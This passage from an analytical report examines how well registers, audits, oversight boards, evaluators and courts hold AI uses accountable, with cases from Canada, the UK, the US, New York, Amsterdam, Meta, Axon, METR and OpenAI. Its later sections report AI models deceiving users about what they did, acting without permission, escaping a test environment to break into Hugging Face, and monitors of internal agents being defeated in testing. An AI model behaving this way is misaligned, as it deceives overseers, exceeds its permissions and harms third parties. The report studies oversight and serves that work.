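Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. For years there was no official list of systems to compare the assessments with. Global News reported that before the government published its own list, Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, had compiled a database of hundreds of federal government uses of AI.

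Canada's federal government launched its AI Register in November 2025. The register covers over 400 systems at 42 institutions and leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das and Ahmed (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems and found that departments used 86% of them internally, to work more efficiently.

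Many of the 409 systems don't need an assessment, so dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate. For example, a tool that helps staff search documents makes no decision about a client. If all the internal systems were exempt, only about 57 would remain, but an internal tool that ranks applications for an officer may well fall under the directive. Das and Guha also found that 44% of Canada's records described systems still in development, which don't yet need a final assessment. An outsider who finds a system without a published assessment therefore often can't tell whether the department has broken the rules. This is another case of null compliance, even though the government wrote the rules and owns the systems. Adding a column to the register that states whether the directive applies to each system, with a link to its assessment, would mostly solve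 the problem.

Das and Ahmed mainly criticise the register for describing AI as reliable equipment. It leaves out how much discretion staff have, how they are trained and what they do when the system's output is uncertain, so it offers "visibility without contestability". An applicant could learn that a system exists but not how to dispute its output. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026, with information on training data, bias, accountability and quality checks.

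### The UK's transparency records

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a standard form on which UK public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. A named senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its records. In March 2024 there were only seven records, and just eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office, which audits central government, that they were "always or usually compliant", as Computer Weekly reported. A year later there were 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress and asked for an update on compliance within six months.

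The number rose to 59 in May 2025 and 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Much of the increase probably reflects better disclosure of existing tools. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for tools that departments had already identified by that March.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* goes too far in stating that the government kept this promise and now has "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. The promise covered only tools that departments had already identified, and it excluded arm's-length bodies (public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers). In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*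 (2026). The government therefore cannot say what share of its tools its published records cover.

The standard is a policy, not a law, and Murray explained that the government enforces it through funding requests. A team that asks for money for a tool covered by the standard must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This is a sensible time to ask, since the team could lose the funding. But the team only has to promise a record, and the check may miss tools that a department already owns or adds to existing software at no extra cost. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold details that could harm law enforcement or a supplier's commercial interests, or help people game the tool.

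Das and Guha compared the UK's 133 official records with the 135 UK entries in an independent European catalogue of government AI, and could match only six systems. This suggests that neither list is close to complete. It doesn't mean that the government concealed the other 129 systems in the catalogue, since the researchers accepted only clear matches and the two lists have different rules for what to include.

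### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US government has gone further and told agencies to stop using some AI systems if they lack certain safeguards. The rule is in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as the memorandum is titled, applies the safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. By 3 April 2026 agencies had to do seven things for each such use:

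- Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions.
- Write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
- Monitor the system for poor performance and harm.
- Train the staff who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
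- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies can avoid the safeguards in several ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. An agency can also determine that a use is not high-impact. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. In Bovens's terms, the agency's forum is OMB. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system whose tests the agency skipped can't use it to bring a case.

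After the deadline, journalists asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields in its inventory for all 90 high-impact uses in operation, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

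Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them from a database. The department was in a partial shutdown at the time and may have put the safeguards in place without reporting them, but outsiders had no way to check.

The Department of Energy reclassified its two operational high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot assistants at a national laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights, but they also freed the agencies from all seven duties. New York employers can avoid the bias audit law in a similar way.

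FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos that the Department of Energy did not consider high-impact. Agencies may need few waivers because they are meeting the requirements, but an agency can also avoid needing one by reclassifying a system or leaving its inventory out of date.

Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems from use, which is the best evidence that the rule affected decisions, although the department may have had other reasons. The 90 completed entries are weaker evidence because they don't show whether the tests were any good or what the agency would have done if a system had failed.

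### The New York State Comptroller's follow-up

Auditors can examine the practices behind register entries. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller audited AI governance in New York City, using a sample of agencies that included the police and the child welfare service, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The Comptroller made three recommendations, including that the city adopt a unified framework for AI. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Comptroller judged in a follow-up published on 27 August 2026 that the city's technology office had "partially implemented" all three.

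The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun developing a risk assessment process. It still had no requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State reports that it also lacked a formal process for public complaints, and that some risk assessments were voluntary for agencies. The city had therefore mostly completed measures that show oversight exists, and the missing ones were mostly those that would have governed decisions.

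The follow-up describes the situation in April 2026. A law required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to evaluate agencies' tools and handle complaints. The city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further when the follow-up appeared.

An audit of this kind checks governance, not whether the city's AI treats residents well. Auditors can come closer to measuring that by examining what a system produces. In the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, the New York City Comptroller, a separate city official, examined the MyCity website and concluded that its AI chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. A resident could lose money by following inaccurate advice, and a review of the city's policies alone would probably have missed the problem.

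### What a longer register means

New York City also publishes a yearly list of algorithmic tools. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics to make or support decisions affecting the public. The list for 2025 contains 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). A city spokesperson cited the record number as a sign of progress. The State Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory.

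The increase could mean that agencies were using more AI, that they had become more honest about tools they already had, or both. A change in the definition of a tool could also have lengthened the list. The number of agencies on the list nearly doubled, and at least some of the newcomers probably used reportable tools in 2022, but the totals alone don't show how much each explanation contributed. The date each tool came into use would help separate late disclosure from new AI. The longer list would mainly reflect late disclosure if most of the additional tools were already running in 2022, and new AI if agencies introduced most of them afterwards. This problem resembles the detection effect in records of harm.

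The same dates would show how long agencies take to disclose a tool. People can't object to a tool they haven't heard of, so a register that lists every tool two years late gives them little protection.

To estimate a register's coverage, researchers need a list that the agencies did not write, such as one drawn from contracts, budgets or press reports. Redden's database served this purpose in Canada. Comparing the number of agencies that declare AI with the total number of agencies is rougher, but it can still reveal a problem. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reported that only 13 of New York State's roughly 100 agencies had publicly declared AI that could "directly impact the public". The other agencies may have none, but the vague wording lets them decide that their AI doesn't count.

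Completeness, the share of a register's fields that agencies fill in, is relatively easy to measure but can mislead about how much information a register provides. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from around the world and sorted their contents into 23 kinds of information. The US inventory asked for 21 of these, and agencies filled in 54.9% on average. Argentina's register asked for five, and its agencies filled in all of them. The average US record therefore contained about twice as many kinds of information, even though Argentina's register was more complete. It also matters which information a register asks for. Only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal, and many agencies left it blank.

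Entry counts are also a poor way to compare countries. Only about half of the records with a known stage described systems in operation, and most of the rest were pilots or still in development. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs agencies to report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so a tool used by thousands of civil servants may add very little to the US total of 3,611.

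### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience with a welfare model called Smart Check provides much more detail than any register. The city wanted software to replace caseworkers in deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, so being wrongly flagged harms even people who later get the money. The Netherlands also had a recent warning from a national scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm.

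Amsterdam took most of the precautions that experts recommend in its welfare AI experiment, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the result of a joint investigation by three news organisations. The city chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, left out nationality, gender and age, and assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection advisers approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city removed some variables in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, though it had no power to stop it.

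Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on real applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the investigation, gives the error rates. Two of them point in opposite directions:

- Share of all applicants in the group whom the model wrongly flagged: 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants
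- Share of flagged applicants whom the model had flagged wrongly: 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% of Dutch applicants

The model flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, so they were more likely to face a needless investigation, even though its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, making a model fairer by one measure generally makes it less fair by another. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, since this spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly.

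By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap almost disappeared. They had also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

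In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Chance may explain part of this, given the modest number of applications. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

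Official accounts of the project are unreliable about these results. The model's entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, correctly marks it as out of use. But two years after the pilot ended, the entry still claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, states that the pilot "yielded positive results" on the chosen measures. Lighthouse Reports' account is more credible because it gives error rates that the city itself calculated, and because it fits Groot Wassink's explanation that the algorithm contained "enormous bias".

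### Whether stopping a project is a success

The decision to end Smart Check is an example of the third level of effect, a changed decision, and the evidence for it is unusually good. When the first tests showed bias, the team knew that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the problem. After the pilot, staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Groot Wassink refused. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. Bovens observed that actors often anticipate a forum's disapproval, as Groot Wassink did here.

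The city stopped the project because it had measured errors on live applications and a politician would have to defend the results. The assessments and expert approvals deserve less credit, because none of them stopped it. Without the measurements, the model might have stayed in use for years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

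The effect on harm is much less clear. The pilot involved real applicants, and some of them probably faced investigations they would otherwise have avoided. Stopping the pilot protected later applicants from that version of the model. But Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could easily have reduced investigations by raising the score needed to flag an applicant, although the reversed bias would have been harder to fix. A better version might have wronged fewer people than the caseworkers do, or it might have failed again.

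The number of cancelled projects is also a poor measure of oversight in general. An agency that starts many reckless projects will have more to cancel than a careful one, and a project that managers drop early because they expect objections leaves no record. It is more useful to compare a cancelled system with whatever replaces it. In Amsterdam, Smart Check gave way to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, so nobody can yet tell whether applicants are better off without Smart Check.

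## Case histories of oversight bodies, outside evaluators and courts

Amsterdam's decision to end Smart Check is among the best documented decisions about AI. A single case can show whether an objection changed a particular decision, though not how often oversight works.

### How a single case can show influence

To show that a forum influenced a decision, researchers need records of what the organisation planned before anyone objected, the objection itself, and the change that followed. They also have to consider what else could have caused the change. Political scientists call this method process tracing.

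Suppose the hardware chain plans to reject everyone who scores below 60. Its hiring committee objects that this excludes too many older applicants, and two weeks later the chain lowers the cut-off to 50. The committee may have caused the change, but if the shops were short of staff at the time, the chain might have lowered the cut-off anyway.

A detail that only one of the explanations predicts can help to decide between them. If the chain also stopped the tool from marking down people who left school long ago, the committee is the better explanation, because a staff shortage would be no reason for that change. It is often easier to establish that advice failed, since an organisation that goes ahead exactly as planned has plainly not followed it.

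### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised during testing. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

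The plan, the objection and the change are therefore all on record, and the launch was only days or weeks away. But nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which weakens it. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Without the test scores and a standard set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied an existing rule or made a judgement at the time.

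There are several rival explanations. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned run of one type of training. California's attorney general announced an investigation in September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, the meeting at which they signed the White House accord.

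Some people also suspect that OpenAI wanted publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, finds this unconvincing because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI had a large developer event the next day.

The researchers' results help explain why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in particular, because they identify two specific ways in which it was worse than the model already on sale. Political pressure explains only why OpenAI would want to look careful that week. The most likely explanation is that testing singled out this model and the events of the summer made managers more willing to act on the results. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI did when a model did badly on the same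 tests and political pressure was lower.

The decision's effect on harm is uncertain. Users kept the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported, as Jackson noted, that this model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the new version is more honest and asks permission more often, the delay probably prevented some harm. Publishing results from the same two tests for all three models would help to show whether it did. Holding back a model also doesn't prevent harm from its use inside the company, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on experimental models.

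### Axon's ethics board

The OpenAI researchers criticised their own company's model. In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside advisers, who could make recommendations but could not forbid anything.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, for situations in which an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much broader plan to put such drones in schools. Board members had urged the company not to announce it. Smith paused the project within days, and nine of the board's 12 members resigned.

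Events up to the announcement are clear evidence that the board failed to influence Axon. The company knew that the board had voted against a trial and knew of the members' pleas, and then proposed something more ambitious than that trial.

The pause is harder to attribute. Smith announced it after public criticism from many sources, including the board's members. The drones were also still only a concept, so Axon gave up little by pausing. The members probably contributed by making the dispute public, but their private advice had not been enough. Resignation was the only consequence they could impose. It can embarrass a company, but a board can use it only once, and members who leave lose access to the company's plans.

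Axon's earlier decision on face recognition is better evidence of influence. In June 2019 its advisory board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and Axon said it would not sell face-matching products for them at that time. Axon might have waited anyway, since unreliable matches would have hurt the product, but the board can reasonably take some credit because the company publicly accepted its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

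That restraint lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the Associated Press reported. The board had objected mainly to the technology as it was in 2019, so a later trial does not necessarily contradict its advice. But the members who might have judged whether the technology had improved enough left in 2022.

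### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more formal power than Axon's board had. It reviews decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, many of which start with automated systems. Meta must follow the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's recommendations about general policy, but has to respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. Meta funds the board through a trust it cannot revoke, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling.

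The board also records what happens to its recommendations, which few oversight bodies do. By the end of 2025 it had made more than 300, and by the board's count Meta had carried out or was making progress on about three-quarters of them.

The three-quarters figure does not mean that the Oversight Board influenced three-quarters of Meta's decisions. The board's tracker separates recommendations that Meta has demonstrably carried out from those that Meta only says it has carried out or says it was already following. A recommendation that Meta was already following changed nothing. Counting recommendations also gives equal weight to large and small requests, and a board that wants a good record can ask for things it expects Meta to accept.

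Individual recommendations are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Oversight Board found that Facebook's rules were not available in Punjabi and recommended a translation, which Meta then provided. The recommendation very probably caused this small change, since Facebook had operated for years without a translation and there is no other obvious reason for it to have acted then.

Another case comes closer to measuring harm. In October 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer, mistaking it for forbidden nudity. Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post once the Oversight Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended better detection of text on images, and Meta improved its software. Over 30 days in early 2023, according to the board, the improvements helped send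 to human review 2,500 breast cancer posts that the system would previously have removed automatically.

This figure compares the new system with what the old one would have done, so it is more informative than a count of recommendations. It does not show how many posts the reviewers kept, and Meta supplied the data. Meta's engineers might eventually have improved the software anyway, but the change closely matched what the board had asked for.

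The board had much less influence on Meta's largest recent policy change. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. In April the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta can therefore accept most of the board's recommendations and still make its most important decisions without the board.

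### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator that frontier developers have used, has no formal power over them. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with Anthropic's research.

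Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. But readers have to accept METR's conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it, although METR did tell them that the missing evidence was important.

In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration. METR depends on Anthropic for access, so its criticism is some evidence of independence.

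Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set out in its own safety policy. It had loosened that policy in February. A developer meets the threshold if the acceleration has happened or is expected.

The order of events does not prove that METR forced the admission. Anthropic must have seen METR's findings before 5 November to redact them, so the gap between the two publications is weak evidence of when the company decided. It may have reached its conclusion before METR did. Both were looking at the same company's data, and faster progress could have led each of them to its statement independently.

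Anthropic also had a separate reason to be frank, because the risk warnings in its filing help protect it from later claims by investors. Its stated reasons also differed from METR's. Anthropic relied on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", whereas METR had found that acceleration was already under way. If METR had persuaded the company, we might expect Anthropic to accept that finding too. But METR's work may still have convinced Anthropic to declare the threshold met, and its lawyers may have preferred the more cautious grounds.

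A draft of the filing from before Anthropic received METR's findings would largely settle whether they influenced the final version. The case for influence would be strong if the draft said that the company had not met the threshold and an internal message cited METR as the reason for the change. Even then, METR would have changed only what Anthropic declared. It would have changed a decision about a model if Anthropic had, for example, added safeguards or delayed a planned training run in response.

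METR's earlier work at Anthropic was narrower. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Anthropic was unlikely to fix these without first learning of them, so any repairs would be good evidence of METR's influence, provided that Anthropic confirmed the repairs and METR tested them again.

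### Proposals for deeper outside assessment

In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to give outside assessors better access and more independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to check a developer's safety claims against unpublished information, which could include the inner workings of its models, its training methods, its allocation of computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it.

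Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception at the highest. The researchers recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for all developers of the most advanced AI. They say the leading companies should soon reach the second, where auditors see more private information and take less on trust. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

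To protect auditors' independence, the researchers would require auditors to disclose financial ties to the company. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company. Another body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the researchers work for organisations that could win business from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC. This is a reason to look closely at their claim that the system would work, though it does not make the safeguards less sensible.

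*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work continuously within the developer, normally in its offices, with the same access as employees who do similar safety work. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information, and the evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months.

Under this proposal, the developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it. The evaluators would control the text and state whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matured, concerns that nobody else dealt with would go to a government body. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and then report on its progress. Outsiders could trace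 the evaluators' influence much more easily because the objection and the developer's response would be in one record.

Charnock and colleagues describe how far existing practice falls short. After the Hugging Face incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

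Working inside a company can also weaken an evaluator's independence. US regulators have long stationed examiners at large banks, a practice that Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He found that supervisors had been too deferential and that some had come to share the banks' point of view. AI evaluators who want to be invited back may be more vulnerable to this than bank examiners, because they lack legal authority and rely only on an agreement with the developer.

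### The housing advertisement settlement

A court can require a company to cooperate. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the way its software chose who would see advertisements for homes broke the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides settled the same day.

The complaint concerned both the tools that let advertisers pick an audience and the algorithm that determined which members of that audience would see an advertisement. Suppose a landlord selects an audience that is half women, but the software predicts that men are more likely to click and shows the advertisement mostly to them. Many women then never see the advertisement, even though the landlord did not ask to exclude them.

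Under the settlement, Meta stopped offering one of the audience tools and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year:

- For sex, a gap of at most 10% in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered
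- For estimated race or ethnicity, a gap of at most 10% in 81.0% of them

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 58% of the people who see the advertisement, the gap is 8 percentage points and the advertisement meets the standard. The consulting firm Guidehouse was to check the figures regularly as an independent reviewer, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 2026. The fine was $115,054, the legal maximum, and equalled about half a minute of Meta's revenue that year.

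This is the strongest evidence of influence in any of these cases. In 2019 Meta settled with civil rights groups by agreeing to limit how housing advertisers could choose their audience. That year, researchers showed that ad delivery could still be skewed when the advertiser's choices were neutral, and the US housing department formally charged Meta. Meta built the new system after discussions with the government, to meet targets the two had agreed. Bad publicity alone might have led the company to change something, but would hardly have led it to accept these percentages and a reviewer who reported on them.

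The effect on people looking for homes is more doubtful. Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying advertisements (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They found that it narrowed the gaps but made advertisers pay more per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people.

They also criticised the targets, which count how often Meta shows an advertisement rather than how many different people see it. Meta could meet the targets by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group. If an advertisement used to reach 60 men and 40 women and now reaches 40 of each, the disparity has gone but no more women see it than before. The settlement changed how Meta's software worked and reduced a measured disparity, but this does not show that more people from disadvantaged groups found homes.

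### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI is at a much earlier stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave dangerously, removed safeguards while testing them, and used a test environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

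Bonta argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public with promises of secure tests and constant monitoring. He also argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares, because anyone with an internet-connected computer could be a victim. The deception claim depends on OpenAI's published promises. A company that had promised less might have been harder to sue for deception, which could lead other developers to write vaguer policies.

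The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Xinhua, it is also asking for the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations by each defendant would cost $5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford, while a million each would cost $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The judge in that case had counted individual marketing communications as violations.

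OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions. He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

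The reply does not answer the claim that OpenAI's promises were misleading, since a company can mislead the public about a problem its competitors share. It has some force as a complaint about fairness. Four days earlier, several non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges similar losses of control at several of them.

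The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and did not give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court could order it to hand over more. That may be the suit's most useful effect, because dated internal records would show what managers knew before the incident and whether anyone had objected. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

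OpenAI's earlier dealings with California Attorney General Bonta illustrate the risk of vague promises. In October 2025, after an 18-month investigation of the company's restructuring plans, his office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later, he accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. A promise to prioritize safety is much harder to check than a target of 91.7%.

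The suit's own effect will be hard to isolate. OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring in August, before the suit was filed, although fear of being sued may have contributed. Any later changes could also be responses to the non-profits' suit, the White House accord or the cases that at least eight other states have brought over harm from ChatGPT. A court order requiring a specific measure that OpenAI had resisted would be clearer evidence.

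### How the cases compare

The bodies in these cases had very different means of influencing a company:

| Case | Power to block | Access to information | Independence | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal review | The company can cancel a release; its researchers' own power is unclear | Direct testing of the model | Low: OpenAI employs the reviewers | Two general reasons, without the scores |
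| Axon's ethics board | None | What Axon chose to share | Outside members, chosen by the company | Yes, in public statements and reports |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Over individual posts, but not policy | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Fairly high: a trust pays for it | Full decisions and a record of responses |
| METR at Anthropic | None | Internal data | Separate organisation, but it needs the company's consent | Yes, with the most informative evidence redacted |
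| US Justice Department and Meta | Court-enforced settlement | Regular figures, checked by a reviewer | High | Complaint, settlement and targets |
| California and OpenAI | A court could order changes | Disputed, though the court can compel disclosure | High | Allegations only, with no judgment yet |

None of the overseers had both full access and full independence. The people who knew GPT-6.1 Astra best worked for OpenAI, while California's lawyers, who are independent of the company, were still arguing over documents four months after the incident. More independent overseers often get less access, because a company shares more with people it controls or trusts.

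The power to block a company's plans mattered less than one might expect. Neither METR nor Axon's board had it. METR could still publish a criticism that a company preparing to sell shares could not easily ignore, and Axon's board members helped to make a project embarrassing. Both depended on others to react. Legal power produced the most specific change, but slowly. More than four years passed between the housing department's charge against Meta and the deadline for the final targets, long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models.

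Outsiders can assess the breast cancer case more easily than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra because the Oversight Board published its reasons, what it had asked for and what Meta did afterwards. OpenAI's process may have been much more careful, but outsiders have only an interview and a short statement to judge it by.

### Why published cases are unusual

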